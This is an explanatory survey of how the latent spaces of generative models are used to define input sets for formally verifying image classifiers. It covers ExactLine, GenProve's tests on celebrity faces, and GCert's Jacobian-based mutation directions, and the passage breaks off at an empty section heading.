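# Using the latent space of generative models to define the input sets over which image classifiers are verified

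## What it means to verify a classifier over a set of generated images

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as the digit 7 or "stop sign". To verify a neural network is to try to prove mathematically that it behaves as required on every input in a specified set. The requirement is usually robustness, meaning that the label should stay the same when the image changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Researchers have to specify those changes, and most have chosen small changes to individual pixels.

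Between about 2019 and 2023, several groups developed another way to define the set. They used a generative model, a network that produces images from short vectors of numbers, and chose a region of those vectors. A verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every image the model generates from that region. This method can be used to prove results about changes that nobody has a formula for, such as a turning head or falling rain, but the proof then depends on a second learned network.

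### The verification problem and the pixel ball

A verification problem consists of a classifier f, a set S of images and a label y. A verifier tries to determine whether f(x) = y for every x in S. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, splits this condition into a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. His example uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each image is a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels, represented by 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The precondition is that every pixel of x is within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel in a given image c, and the postcondition is that x and c receive the same label. An image that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition is a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP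 2026)*, add a time limit to each problem, since a verifier may also stop without an answer.

The set S is the perturbation set of the image. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, describe it informally as the examples that one considers equivalent to the original. The usual choice is a ball of radius ε in pixel space:

S = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}

Researchers commonly measure the distance by the maximum norm, the largest change in any single pixel, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) still does so. Albarghouthi's example is such a ball with ε = 0.1. Pixel balls are suited to modeling sensor noise and the faint patterns that an attacker might add to an image. They have an exact definition, always contain the original image, and have straight edges, which make computation easier for verifiers.

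A ball around an image is a poor input set when the change to be covered is large. If a pen stroke moves sideways by its own width, some pixels go from black to white, a change of nearly 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a ball wide enough to include the shifted digit also includes nearly every possible image. Even at ε = 0.5, the ball around any image includes the grey square with every pixel at 0.5. No classifier can be robust at that radius around both a 3 and a 7, because it would have to give the grey square both labels.

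*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection for changes of camera position. A big enough pixel ball may contain the new view of the scene, but it also contains so many other images, most of them noise, that the resulting bounds are too loose to establish robustness. For flat surfaces such as traffic signs, the paper instead derives an explicit formula for each pixel's value from the position and angle of the camera, then verifies over a range of angles. Rotation and brightness changes also have formulas, but *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) points out that many other changes, such as a person's eyes opening or closing, do not. Learned generators are meant to handle these changes.

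### Generators, encoders and latent codes

A generator G maps a latent code z, a vector with far fewer entries than the image has pixels, to an image G(z). Most codes produce something that resembles the training images, even though most possible combinations of pixel values are noise. A small change to the code tends to change the image in a way people can name. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) lists earlier findings that particular latent dimensions correspond to the pose of a face, its expression, or the orientation of a car.

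In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random vectors, called codes, into images while a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. Training adjusts the generator until the second network can no longer do so reliably. A basic GAN has no encoder to map a photograph back to a code. Finding a photograph's code therefore requires inverting the generator, either by training an encoder afterwards or by searching for the code whose image is closest to the photograph.

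A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds an encoder to the generator, which is here called the decoder. The encoder maps an image x to the mean μ(x) and spread σ(x) of a normal distribution, a code z is sampled from that distribution, and the decoder turns z back into an image. Training pushes the output towards x and the distribution of codes towards a standard one, usually a normal distribution around zero. Hanspal and Lomuscio note in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* that pushing the codes towards a standard distribution is useful for verification, because nearly all of them then lie in a bounded part of the latent space.

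The conditional variant gives the networks a second input. Wong and Kolter train one on pairs of images, each an original and an altered version, such as the same room under different lighting. The decoder receives the original image together with z. Because the original already shows the room, z only has to encode the lighting, and varying z produces altered versions of that image.

### The composed network

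The central step takes one line. Choose a latent region Z, and let the perturbation set be everything the generator makes from it:

S = {G(z) : z ∈ Z}

Then f(x) = y for every x in S exactly when f(G(z)) = y for every z in Z. The second statement is also a verification problem, but for the composed network f∘G, whose input is the latent code. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, describe this as absorbing the generator into the classifier. S is a thin curved sheet in pixel space with no convenient description, while Z is a shape that fits on one line of a specification file. A verifier built for pixel balls can in principle take the composed network as it stands, but it has to analyze the generator's layers as well as the classifier's, and image generators are usually large.

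Most work on the subject uses a segment, a ball or a box for Z. A segment consists of the points z₁ + α(z₂ − z₁), with α between 0 and 1. Its ends may be the codes of two photographs, say of one object in two poses, or it may start at one code and follow a direction that changes a single feature. A ball contains every code within distance ε of a centre, so it covers combinations of all the changes the generator has learned, up to a certain size. A box sets a lower and an upper limit for each latent coordinate. If the two limits are equal for all but one or two coordinates, only the features controlled by those one or two vary.

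The shape of the latent set affects the proof as well as its meaning. A line segment has one dimension however many latent coordinates there are, which makes an exact calculation feasible for some networks. Boxes suit verifiers that track a range for each number. A ball often has to be enclosed in a box first, and the box fits poorly in high dimensions. With 64 latent coordinates, the corners of the smallest box around a ball of radius r are 8r from the centre. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses another shape, dividing the latent space of driving images into convex polytopes, which are regions with flat faces.

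### How a verifier reaches an answer

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. It is harder to build a sound verifier that also proves properties.

Both can be achieved together for piecewise linear networks. The most common activation function, the ReLU, returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which ReLUs have positive inputs selects one piece of the network, on which the whole network is an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) and checking the property is a routine linear problem. A complete verifier can in effect check every piece, but a network with n ReLUs may have 2ⁿ of them. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader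 and Vechev, 2021) notes that complete verification is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) still describes the computation required by complete methods as "generally unaffordable for practical use".

Incomplete verifiers save time by over-approximation, which means replacing the set of values a layer can produce with a simpler, larger set. If the property holds on the larger set, it also holds on the true one, so the proof is still sound. The simplest version is interval propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range and computes, for each operation, an output range that is certain to contain every value that can occur.

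A two-neuron network that Albarghouthi uses shows how interval arithmetic loses information. The first neuron negates its input x, and the second adds the result to x, so the output is always 0. If x ranges over [0, 1], the first neuron has the range [−1, 0]. Adding [0, 1] to [−1, 0] then gives [−1, 1] for the second neuron. The lower end, −1, would require x = 0 and −x = −1 at the same time, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for both numbers coming from the same x.

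Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to that output and gives label A whenever the result is positive. The true result is always 0.6, so the label never changes, but the computed interval is [−0.4, 1.6], which includes negative values, so the proof fails. Splitting the input into [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] fixes this. The interval for the sum is then [−0.5, 0.5] on each half, and adding 0.6 gives [0.1, 1.1], which is entirely positive. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the output and, where the bound is too weak, splits the problem and tries again.

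All the pixels of a generated image depend on the same few latent coordinates, just as x and −x in the example above depend on the same x. A verifier that computes a separate range for each pixel of G(z) and passes those ranges to f loses these dependencies. The result is a box in pixel space that includes noise images, which is the kind of input set the generator was supposed to replace. Treating f∘G as one network helps only if the method preserves some of the dependencies. Albarghouthi describes a method that does this using zonotopes, which store each value as a sum of shared variables and give exactly 0 in the example. Training a network to suit plain intervals also has limits. Mirman and colleagues prove that for any ReLU network that classifies just three points on a line, there is some true robustness property that interval propagation without splitting cannot establish.

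Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in rounded arithmetic, so soundness needs a small qualification. Ladner and colleagues report that a counterexample very close to the decision boundary can be valid or invalid depending on such numerical details, and they had to keep the same software version and hardware to get reproducible verdicts.

### Proof and testing

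Testing a classifier on images generated from random codes in Z takes much less computation than verifying it. Any error found this way is a genuine error on a generated image, but finding no errors is weaker evidence because Z contains infinitely many codes. Hanspal and Lomuscio conclude that no amount of testing or searching in the latent space can give a guarantee about all of them. If the classifier fails on one code in 100,000, ten thousand random draws will miss every failure about nine times out of ten. A search that follows the classifier's gradients towards an error does better than random draws, but it may also miss errors.

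*Generate and Verify* (2020) contrasts testing a classifier on finite sets of generated images with verifying it on infinite ones. A verifier can also take a middle approach by computing lower and upper bounds on the fraction of Z that receives the right label. Unlike a percentage estimated by sampling, these probabilistic bounds are guaranteed to contain the true fraction.

### Two readings of a certificate

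Suppose a sound verifier has proved that f(G(z)) = y for every z in Z. Apart from rounding error, this guarantees that the classifier gives the label y to every image G can generate from that region. Anyone who wants to deploy the classifier cares about a broader claim, that the classifier handles the variation those images represent, and the proof does not establish this. For instance, it does not show that the classifier will recognise a particular person with the head turned by any angle up to 30 degrees.

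The first obstacle is the reconstruction gap, the difference between a real image x and the image G(E(x)) that the generator G produces from the code E(x), where E is the encoder. A pixel ball is centred on x, but a latent region is centred on E(x), so x itself may lie outside the certified set. One can run the classifier on x directly, but not on all its real variants. Wong and Kolter therefore measure the distance from a real variant to the nearest image in the generated set, which they call the approximation error. They observe that a pixel ball has zero approximation error for the changes it defines.

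If a real image lies even a small distance δ from some G(z), the certificate establishes the label at G(z) but not at the real image. Extending it to the real image would require a further proof, for instance that f is also constant on a pixel ball of radius δ around every generated image. That is harder to prove than either constancy over the generated images alone or constancy on a pixel ball around a single image.

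The generated set can also include too much or too little. If it includes images that do not belong, such as a face that turns into another person's partway through, the proof may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but reply that a failed proof produces a counterexample, which a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier or the generator is to blame. This helps when a proof fails, but a poor generator does the most harm when the proof succeeds and there is no counterexample to inspect. In the extreme case, G ignores z and always returns the same correctly labelled picture, so every proof succeeds. Hanspal and Lomuscio describe a more realistic case, in which a decoder fails to reproduce some attribute and the verification then wrongly suggests that the classifier is insensitive to it.

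Yuan and colleagues treat changes absent from the generator's training data as out of scope. They argue that no verification tool covers properties it did not check, and that users can retrain the generator on the missing cases. That seems right when a change is missing altogether, because a user who knows that the training photographs contained no closed eyes can discount the certificate accordingly. But if the generator closes the eyes only halfway, the user gets the same certificate with no warning that fully closed eyes were not covered.

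## Segments between two encoded images: ExactLine and GenProve

A segment is the easiest to verify of the latent regions in use. In a piecewise linear network, an affine layer maps a straight line to a straight line, and a ReLU layer can only add bends. The images generated from a latent segment therefore form a chain of straight pieces in pixel space, and the classifier's scores along the segment form another such chain. A program that finds every bend can work out the label at each of the infinitely many codes on the segment.

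*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, an algorithm for finding the bends, and tested it on image classifiers and on a network that steers aircraft away from collisions. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) applied the idea in latent space. Its method encodes two images, joins the two codes with a segment, and follows the segment through a decoder and then a classifier. The exact chains often exceeded the graphics card's memory, so the method adds a limited amount of over-approximation.

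### How ExactLine cuts a segment into pieces

ExactLine takes a piecewise linear network f and two inputs, Q and R. It returns points P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ along the segment, starting at Q and ending at R, such that f is affine between each point and the next. Affine functions preserve proportions along a line, so for any α between 0 and 1:

f((1 − α)Pᵢ + αPᵢ₊₁) = (1 − α)f(Pᵢ) + αf(Pᵢ₊₁)

The points and their outputs therefore determine f on the whole segment.

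For a single layer the points are easy to find. An affine layer needs no cuts. In a ReLU layer, the value entering neuron i changes at a constant rate from Qᵢ to Rᵢ, so it passes zero at most once, at

α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)

If this α lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm cuts the segment there. Between neighbouring cuts, every neuron keeps its sign, so the layer is affine there. Max pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small window, so the algorithm cuts the segment wherever a different entry becomes the largest.

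Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy network that takes a person's age and income and returns a loan-approval score and a premium. An applicant aged 20 who earns $30,000 a year expects their income to rise steadily to $50,000 by age 30. Along the segment between these two inputs, the approval score goes from −1 to 2 before the ReLU, and the premium goes from 4 to −2. The score crosses zero a third of the way along and the premium two thirds, so the segment has three pieces. Together they describe the outputs at every moment of the ten years: the approval score is zero until the applicant is 23 years and 4 months old and then rises, while the premium falls to zero at 26 years and 8 months.

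In a deeper network, the algorithm repeats this procedure at each layer, treating every piece of the incoming chain as a new segment to cut. Each piece is an affine image of part of the original segment, so a cut 40% of the way along the piece corresponds to a point 40% of the way along that part. The algorithm can therefore mark every cut on the original segment.

Verification then only requires checking the ends of each piece. On each piece, the score of the required label minus the score of any other label is linear, so its smallest value is at one end. If the required label scores highest at both ends of every piece, it scores highest along the whole segment. ExactLine is therefore sound and complete for segments, apart from rounding errors. Sotoudeh and Thakur use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and note that rounding slightly shifts the positions of the cuts.

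The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces. A neuron can cut each piece it receives only once, so a network with l ReLU layers of d neurons each produces at most on the order of dˡ pieces. For a fixed number of layers, this bound is polynomial in d, whereas a region of many dimensions can contain up to 2ᵈ sign patterns in one layer. In practice, most neurons keep their sign along the whole segment. On three classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Sotoudeh and Thakur counted averages of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on the segment from a black image to a test photograph. Classifiers trained for robustness had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input.

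The algorithm often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. On very large networks of the kind built for ImageNet, it took over an hour, mainly because of the max pooling layers. Storing all the intermediate values often took hundreds of gigabytes.

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared ExactLine with evenly spaced sampling on the aircraft network, varying the distance to an oncoming plane. ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice that the samples had missed, inside a range where the advice was otherwise "weak left".

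For photographs, though, a straight line in pixel space is a cross-fade, where one picture fades out as another fades in. Few people need a classifier to be robust to that. The images along a line in latent space can instead show a head turning, but the exact method then has to analyze the generator as well as the classifier.

### Why convex over-approximations fail: a two-pixel example

Mirman and his co-authors built on ExactLine, and not on one of the faster verifiers that existed in 2020, because of the shape of the generated set. A generator with one latent coordinate t and images of two pixels is enough to show the difficulty:

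G(t) = (1 − ReLU(1 − 2t), ReLU(2t − 1)), with t from 0 to 1

At t = 0 both pixels are black. As t rises to 0.5 the first pixel brightens to white, and from there to t = 1 the second pixel does the same. In the plane of pixel values, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns a right angle up to (1, 1). Suppose a classifier computes the score

s(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ − 0.5| + |x₂ − 0.5| − 0.3

and gives label A whenever the score is positive. An absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so this classifier is piecewise linear as well. ExactLine cuts the segment at t = 0.5, where the generator bends, and at t = 0.25 and t = 0.75, where one of the pixels passes 0.5.

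| t | Image G(t) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | (0.5, 0) | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | (1, 0.5) | 0.2 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.7 |

The score is linear between neighbouring rows, so it never falls below 0.2. Every generated image has label A.

Suppose a verifier encloses the generated images in a convex set before it analyzes the classifier. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The path includes (0, 0) and (1, 1), so any convex set that contains the path also contains their average, (0.5, 0.5). The score there is −0.3, so the verifier has to allow for an image with the wrong label, and the proof fails.

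Even the smallest convex set around the path includes the bad point. That set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the bad point lies on its longest side. Boxes and zonotopes are both convex, so any that contain the path also contain the bad point. Zonotopes avoid the x and −x problem of plain intervals, but they can't exclude the area inside the path's bend.

If the verifier splits the latent segment at t = 0.5, each half generates a straight line, which is already convex, and both proofs succeed. But a verifier that splits by trial and error has to search for the bends, and a decoder for photographs may produce thousands of them.

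Mirman and colleagues point out that the average of a head turned left and the same head turned right is a nonsensical double exposure. Every convex over-approximation of the generated images includes it. A classifier may happen to label it correctly, but the convex set also includes every other mixture of images along the path, and a layer-by-layer verifier adds more such mixtures at each hidden layer. For verification to succeed, the classifier would have to behave well on all of them.

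### GenProve: merging short pieces into boxes

The 2020 preprint calls the verifier ApproxLine. The revised version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), renames it GenProve and adds Alexander Hägele and Pavol Bielik to the original three authors. It appeared at PLDI, a programming languages conference. The preprint treats the generator as one of the things to be certified, while the 2021 abstract presents it mainly as a way to express changes, such as a different age or hair colour, that earlier verifiers for pixel balls and geometric transformations could not handle. Both versions offer the same two kinds of guarantee, a proof for the whole segment and guaranteed bounds on a fraction of it. The measurements below are from the preprint.

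Exact chains become a problem in generators because a good generator has to bend its path a great deal. Images of a turning head follow a strongly curved path through pixel space, whereas a cross-fade follows a straight line. Mirman and colleagues suggest thinking of the number of pieces as the model's "generative resolution", with better models producing more pieces. The chain also takes up a lot of memory, because each point is a complete image or a complete set of values at a hidden layer. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, so at four bytes per number, a chain of 100,000 such images would take about 5 of the 12 gigabytes on their graphics card.

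GenProve stores a mixed list of straight pieces and boxes. At each layer, it cuts the straight pieces exactly as ExactLine does and propagates the boxes with interval arithmetic. Between layers, it may replace a straight piece with the smallest box around it, and several boxes with one box that contains them all. Both replacements are over-approximations, so the result remains sound. GenProve reduces to ExactLine if it never makes these replacements, and to plain interval arithmetic if it puts a box around the whole segment at the start.

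The two-pixel example shows that the choice of pieces to merge matters. If each leg of the path has its own box, the box around the first leg has x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ equal to 0, so interval arithmetic gives a score of at least 0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The second leg gives the same bound, so the proof succeeds. But merging the two boxes gives the whole unit square, which includes (0.5, 0.5).

GenProve merges short, adjacent pieces. Before each convolutional layer, it finds connected chains of more than 1,000 points and moves along each one, putting boxes around the pieces. It stops when it reaches a piece longer than a chosen percentile p of the lengths in that chain, or when it has passed a set share of the points. It then merges the boxes from that stretch into one, leaves the next piece straight, and starts again. In the main experiment on faces, p began at 2%, so any piece outside the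 shortest 2% ended a stretch. If the GPU ran out of memory, the program raised p by half and restarted.

GenProve also stores a weight for each item on the list, which is the fraction of the original latent segment that the item represents. It starts with a single segment of weight 1. When it cuts a piece, it divides the weight in proportion to the lengths of the parts, and when it merges boxes, it adds their weights. It has to store the weights because a network may stretch one part of the segment and compress another, so a piece's weight can't be calculated from its length in pixel space.

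At the output, every straight piece has an exactly known position. GenProve cuts it at the decision boundary and counts the part with the required label. Inside a box the position is unknown. Writing e for the total weight of the straight parts with the required label, the bounds are

lower bound = e + the weight of all boxes that lie entirely on the required side

upper bound = e + the weight of all boxes that lie at least partly on the required side

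The difference between them is the weight of the boxes that straddle the boundary. If no straight part or box reaches the wrong side, the label holds on the entire segment and GenProve reports an ordinary proof.

Mirman and colleagues give a small example. A decoder produces four straight pieces with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and a ReLU layer cuts the first and third in half, making six pieces. GenProve replaces the first five with one box of weight 0.6. After the last layer, the whole box lies on the required side, so at least 60% of the latent segment gets the required label. The remaining piece, with weight 0.4, crosses to the wrong side, and cutting it at the boundary gives the exact percentage. Merging loses no precision here because all five merged pieces were on the required side.

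### Tests on celebrity faces

The main experiments use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as "bald", "young" and "mustache". Mirman and colleagues reduced the images to 64 × 64 pixels. Their decoder has 74,128 neurons and their classifier, which detects all 40 attributes, has 24,676, so the composed network has nearly 100,000. They built two kinds of autoencoder, a standard VAE and one they call CycleAE, each with 32 or 64 latent coordinates. For CycleAE, they trained additional networks to test whether the images looked real and whether the codes followed a normal distribution.

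To compare methods, they chose 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same celebrity with the same attribute labels. For each pair and each attribute, they defined attribute consistency as the fraction of the segment between the two codes on which the detector gives the same answer as at the first end. Each method had 60 seconds to bound this fraction, and a method that ran out of time or memory received the trivial bounds of 0 and 1.

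GenProve's lower and upper bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and it took under 30 seconds. Exact analysis, using the GenProve paper's own GPU version of ExactLine, often ran out of memory. A method based on a hybrid of zonotopes and boxes was the fastest but proved nothing. Random sampling often timed out, even though its answers came with only 99.99% confidence.

How well sampling compares depends on the precision required. The experiment required it to reach a width of 0.002, the same as GenProve's best result. When the true fraction is near one half, a 99.99% confidence interval that narrow takes roughly 3.8 million random codes, while one ten times wider takes about 38,000. Sampling is therefore enough for someone who only needs to know a fraction to within a percentage point. GenProve's clear advantage is that it can also prove that an attribute holds on the whole segment.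 The exact method failed partly because the graphics card had 12 gigabytes of memory, and it would have completed more of the cases on a card with more.

A second comparison, on MNIST digits, was small enough for every method to finish. Mirman and colleagues trained a VAE with 50 latent coordinates and again used 100 pairs. Exact analysis now gave perfect answers but took more than twice as long as GenProve. Two precise zonotope methods, Zonotope and DeepZono, were quick but still proved nothing. This is better evidence for the convexity argument than the result on faces, because memory and time limits did not affect it.

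#### Turning a head

To vary pose, Mirman and colleagues flipped a photograph of a face turned to one side left to right. Decoding the points on the segment between the codes of the original and the mirror image produces faces that look in intermediate directions, so the head appears to turn. None of the 40 attributes concerns pose, so a good detector should give the same output for each attribute along the whole segment.

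They ran this test on four autoencoders, each trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). In the worst case, they proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed constant over the entire segment. The bounds on the average fraction were less than 0.000003 apart, and each took under 50 seconds to compute. Where a proof failed, the detector's answer did change somewhere on the segment, so the boxes caused none of the failures. The CycleAE with 64 latent coordinates did best.

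#### Adding a moustache

The other test changes one attribute and checks the others. Mirman and colleagues used 80,000 training images to compute a "mustache" vector m in latent space. Following an earlier method, they subtracted the average code of faces without a mustache from the average code of faces with one. They then verified the segment from a single face's code to that code plus 2m, along which the decoder gradually adds a mustache.

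They proved 30 of the 40 attributes constant, including "bald" and "young". Since "mustache" is supposed to change, at most 39 should be constant. "NoBeard" was not constant, and GenProve showed that the detector classifies it correctly on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

These bounds are so close that, for practical purposes, GenProve measured the fraction exactly. About 16.5% of the codes on the segment produce a face that the detector no longer classifies as beardless, but the reason is unclear. The detector may be misclassifying moustaches as beards. Or the decoded faces may actually have some beard, because men with moustaches in the training photographs often have beards too, and m contains whatever tends to accompany a moustache. In that case the changed classification is correct.

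### Testing the generator, the classifier or their agreement

Mirman and colleagues recognise this ambiguity. They explain that someone who trusts the classifier can use the calculation to test the generator, and vice versa, while someone who trusts neither can use it only to check whether the two are consistent with each other.

The experiments take more than one of these positions. The head-turning test judges the decoders of four autoencoders against one detector, so it assumes that the detector is right. The moustache test checks whether the detector keeps independent attributes separate, so it assumes that the decoder added a moustache and little else. Only the second assumption is useful for certifying a classifier before it is used, and GenProve can't check it.

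Agreement is a weak property on its own. In the speed comparison, the reference answer is the detector's output for the decoded image at the first endpoint. A detector that always answers "not bald" would therefore score a perfect 1 on "bald", even for pairs of bald men. The moustache test rules out this case by using the true labels. It is harder to rule out a mistake shared by the decoder and the detector, since both were trained on CelebA. If moustaches and beards usually occur together there, the decoder may draw them together and the detector may report them together, so the calculation would find no disagreement.

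When a proof fails, GenProve's straight pieces can be used to find where on the segment the answer changes. A person can then decode the codes on either side of that point and compare the images. There is no such point for the 30 attributes that passed.

### Objections to interpolating between two images

Yuan and colleagues, who later developed the verifier GCert, raise three objections to GenProve's use of two images. The second image may not exist. Interpolation may change attributes other than the intended one. It may also change the intended attribute too much, for instance by rotating the image 90° when the user only wanted to cover smaller rotations.

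The objection about the missing image holds in the usual case. To check whether its classifier recognises a particular person at an angle, a company would need a photograph of that person at that angle, and it could then run the classifier on the photograph directly. Flipping the picture avoids this problem for head pose, because a mirrored face looks roughly like the same face turned the other way, but no such trick exists for ageing or rain. The moustache test needs no second photograph because the far end of its segment comes from adding a vector. GenProve can certify a segment between any two latent points, so the objection applies only when the segment's ends come from encoding two images. GCert relies on directions found without a second image.

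Unintended changes are a more serious problem, because they affect what a certificate means. Two photographs of the same person usually differ in lighting, expression and background as well as in pose, and a segment between their codes changes all of these together. A proof over that segment is still valid, but it covers only that combination of changes. If the proof fails, it may not be clear which change caused the failure.

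Even when the two ends share an attribute, the images between them may not. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) draws on a theoretical result about the best way for a generator to divide its latent space among classes. In that arrangement, each class occupies a convex region, so a segment between two codes of the same class stays within that class. The paper also tests whether GANs preserve the class when interpolating between two random codes whose images belong to the same class. GANs with higher precision, meaning that more of their output resembles real data, tended to preserve it more often.

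So a better generator should reduce the problem, at least for broad classes such as the ten in CIFAR-10. The result is weaker evidence about finer attributes like age or hair colour, which can change while the class remains "face". The test also relies on a trained classifier to label each image, but a verifier can't assume that the classifier it is checking is correct.

Michelis and Becker (2021), in *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, measured the length of a latent path by how much the generated output changes along it. They found curved paths between two codes that were shorter than the straight one, so the output changes more along the straight segment than it needs to. Some of this extra change could be harmless, but it could also be the drift in other attributes that Yuan and colleagues describe.

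If a segment overshoots, one can verify a shorter one, but it is hard to know where to stop because position on a latent segment is not an angle. The halfway code need not produce a head turned halfway. This also affects the probabilistic bounds, since "at least 95% of the segment" means 95% of codes drawn uniformly from it. If most of the turn occurs in a short stretch near the middle, the remaining 5% could include a large share of the angles. Someone who needs a guarantee up to 30° has to measure the angle in the generated images, by eye or with another network.

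All of this assumes a segment in the latent space of a separate generator, although Hanspal and Lomuscio later defined segments on the classifier's own features instead. In either setting, a certificate for a turning head does not cover the same head turning while the person smiles, unless the smile occurs along that segment. Verifying more segments covers more images, but any finite number of segments leaves almost all of a ball or box uncovered. Sotoudeh and Thakur list regions of higher dimension as future work, and their polynomial limit on the number of pieces does not extend to those regions.

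## Moving a latent code along one direction: GCert

GCert, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, also verifies a classifier along a latent segment, but it needs only one photograph. It finds the photograph's code z and moves it in a direction s that changes one feature, such as how wide the eyes are open. Every altered image has the form

x′ = G(z + δs), with δ between 0 and δmax

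where s has length 1, so δ is the distance moved. All the altered images come from the segment between z and z + δmax·s, which ExactLine or GenProve can then analyze. Yuan and colleagues call each kind of change a mutation. They treat rotation, rain, painting styles and facial features in this way, and they claim the first sound and complete verification for such changes.

The claim depends on independence, meaning that moving along s changes only the intended feature, and continuity, meaning that the feature changes gradually. Yuan and colleagues rely on the choice of direction for independence and add a penalty to the generator's training to produce continuity.

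### Finding directions with the Jacobian

If the code moves from z by a small step Δz, the image changes by approximately J(z)Δz. Here J is the Jacobian of the generator, a table of derivatives in which the entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which pixel value i changes with latent coordinate j. The squared size of the change is

‖JΔz‖² = Δzᵀ(JᵀJ)Δz

so the matrix JᵀJ is enough to compare how strongly small steps in different directions alter the image. It is also much smaller than J. For a 256 × 256 colour image and 512 latent coordinates, J has 196,608 rows and JᵀJ has 512.

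GCert splits this matrix into a simple part and a remainder, a technique from an earlier image-editing method called LowRankGAN. Choi, Hwang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022), write the problem as

minimise ‖L‖* + γ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = JᵀJ

The term ‖L‖*, the sum of L's singular values, favours a low-rank matrix, which depends on only a few directions. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the remainder S, and γ sets how heavily that remainder counts. A singular value decomposition of L then gives a full set of mutually orthogonal directions. If L has rank r, the first r directions change the image and the others leave it nearly unchanged. The decomposition doesn't show what each direction changes, so a person has to look at the resulting images and decide, for example, that one direction turns the head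 and another changes the hair.

On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits at 256 × 256 pixels, Yuan and colleagues found a rank of around 35 and took this as the number of independent mutations available. But the rank depends on γ. When γ is near zero, S can absorb the whole matrix with almost no penalty, leaving L with rank 0. When γ is very large, S must be zero and L keeps the full rank of JᵀJ. Choi and colleagues tried a range of settings on part of StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces, and the estimated rank did not stabilize. Their own method uses a statistical test to separate signal from noise, but it also needs a threshold. It returned ranks above 200 unless they first discarded the smallest singular values. The rank of around 35 therefore describes the generator at one setting and should not be read as the number of ways in which a face can change.

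### Changing one part of the image

To change only the eyes, GCert divides the pixels into a foreground, here the eye region, and a background containing everything else. It computes a separate Jacobian for each. The foreground Jacobian gives directions v that alter the eyes, although they may alter the rest of the face as well. The background Jacobian gives a set of directions that leave the background nearly unchanged. If N is the matrix with those directions as its columns, GCert replaces v with its projection onto them:

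s = NNᵀv

For example, suppose the latent space has three coordinates and, near z, the background depends only on the second. The columns of N are then the first and third axes. Projecting the eye direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) sets its second entry to zero and gives s = (0.6, 0, 0), so small moves from z along s don't change the background.

The projection can also undo the orthogonality that GCert started with. The vector (0.8, −0.6, 0) is orthogonal to v and might represent another change to the eyes. Its projection is (0.8, 0, 0), which points the same way as s, so the two mutations are no longer separate.

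The user has to specify where the eyes are. The code that Yuan, Wang and Su released with GCert, *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, defines facial regions as rectangles at fixed positions. In its example for 256 × 256 portraits, the eye region is 20 pixels high and 115 wide. This works if the eyes are in the same place in every portrait, but real glasses would usually extend beyond such a thin strip.

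### Rotation and weather

Ordinary photographs of digits contain little systematic rotation, so a generator trained on them has no clear latent direction for rotation. Yuan and colleagues therefore rotate, shift, scale and shear the training images at random before training the generator. They then treat the whole image as foreground and look for directions in the usual way. They expect the generator to fill in rotation angles missing from the training set.

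Styles such as rain or fog need a different design, so Yuan and colleagues train a separate CycleGAN for each one. A CycleGAN is a network that takes an image and returns it in another style. It is trained on two collections of images, such as sunny and rainy scenes, which need not show the same places. One generator turns sunny scenes into rainy ones, another does the reverse, and a scene that goes through both should come back unchanged. The generator also receives a number δ, which sets the strength of the effect and replaces the latent code. Since each network has only one style, GCert doesn't have to search for a direction. It also doesn't have to find a code for the photograph, because the photograph itself is an input.

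### Orthogonal directions and independent features

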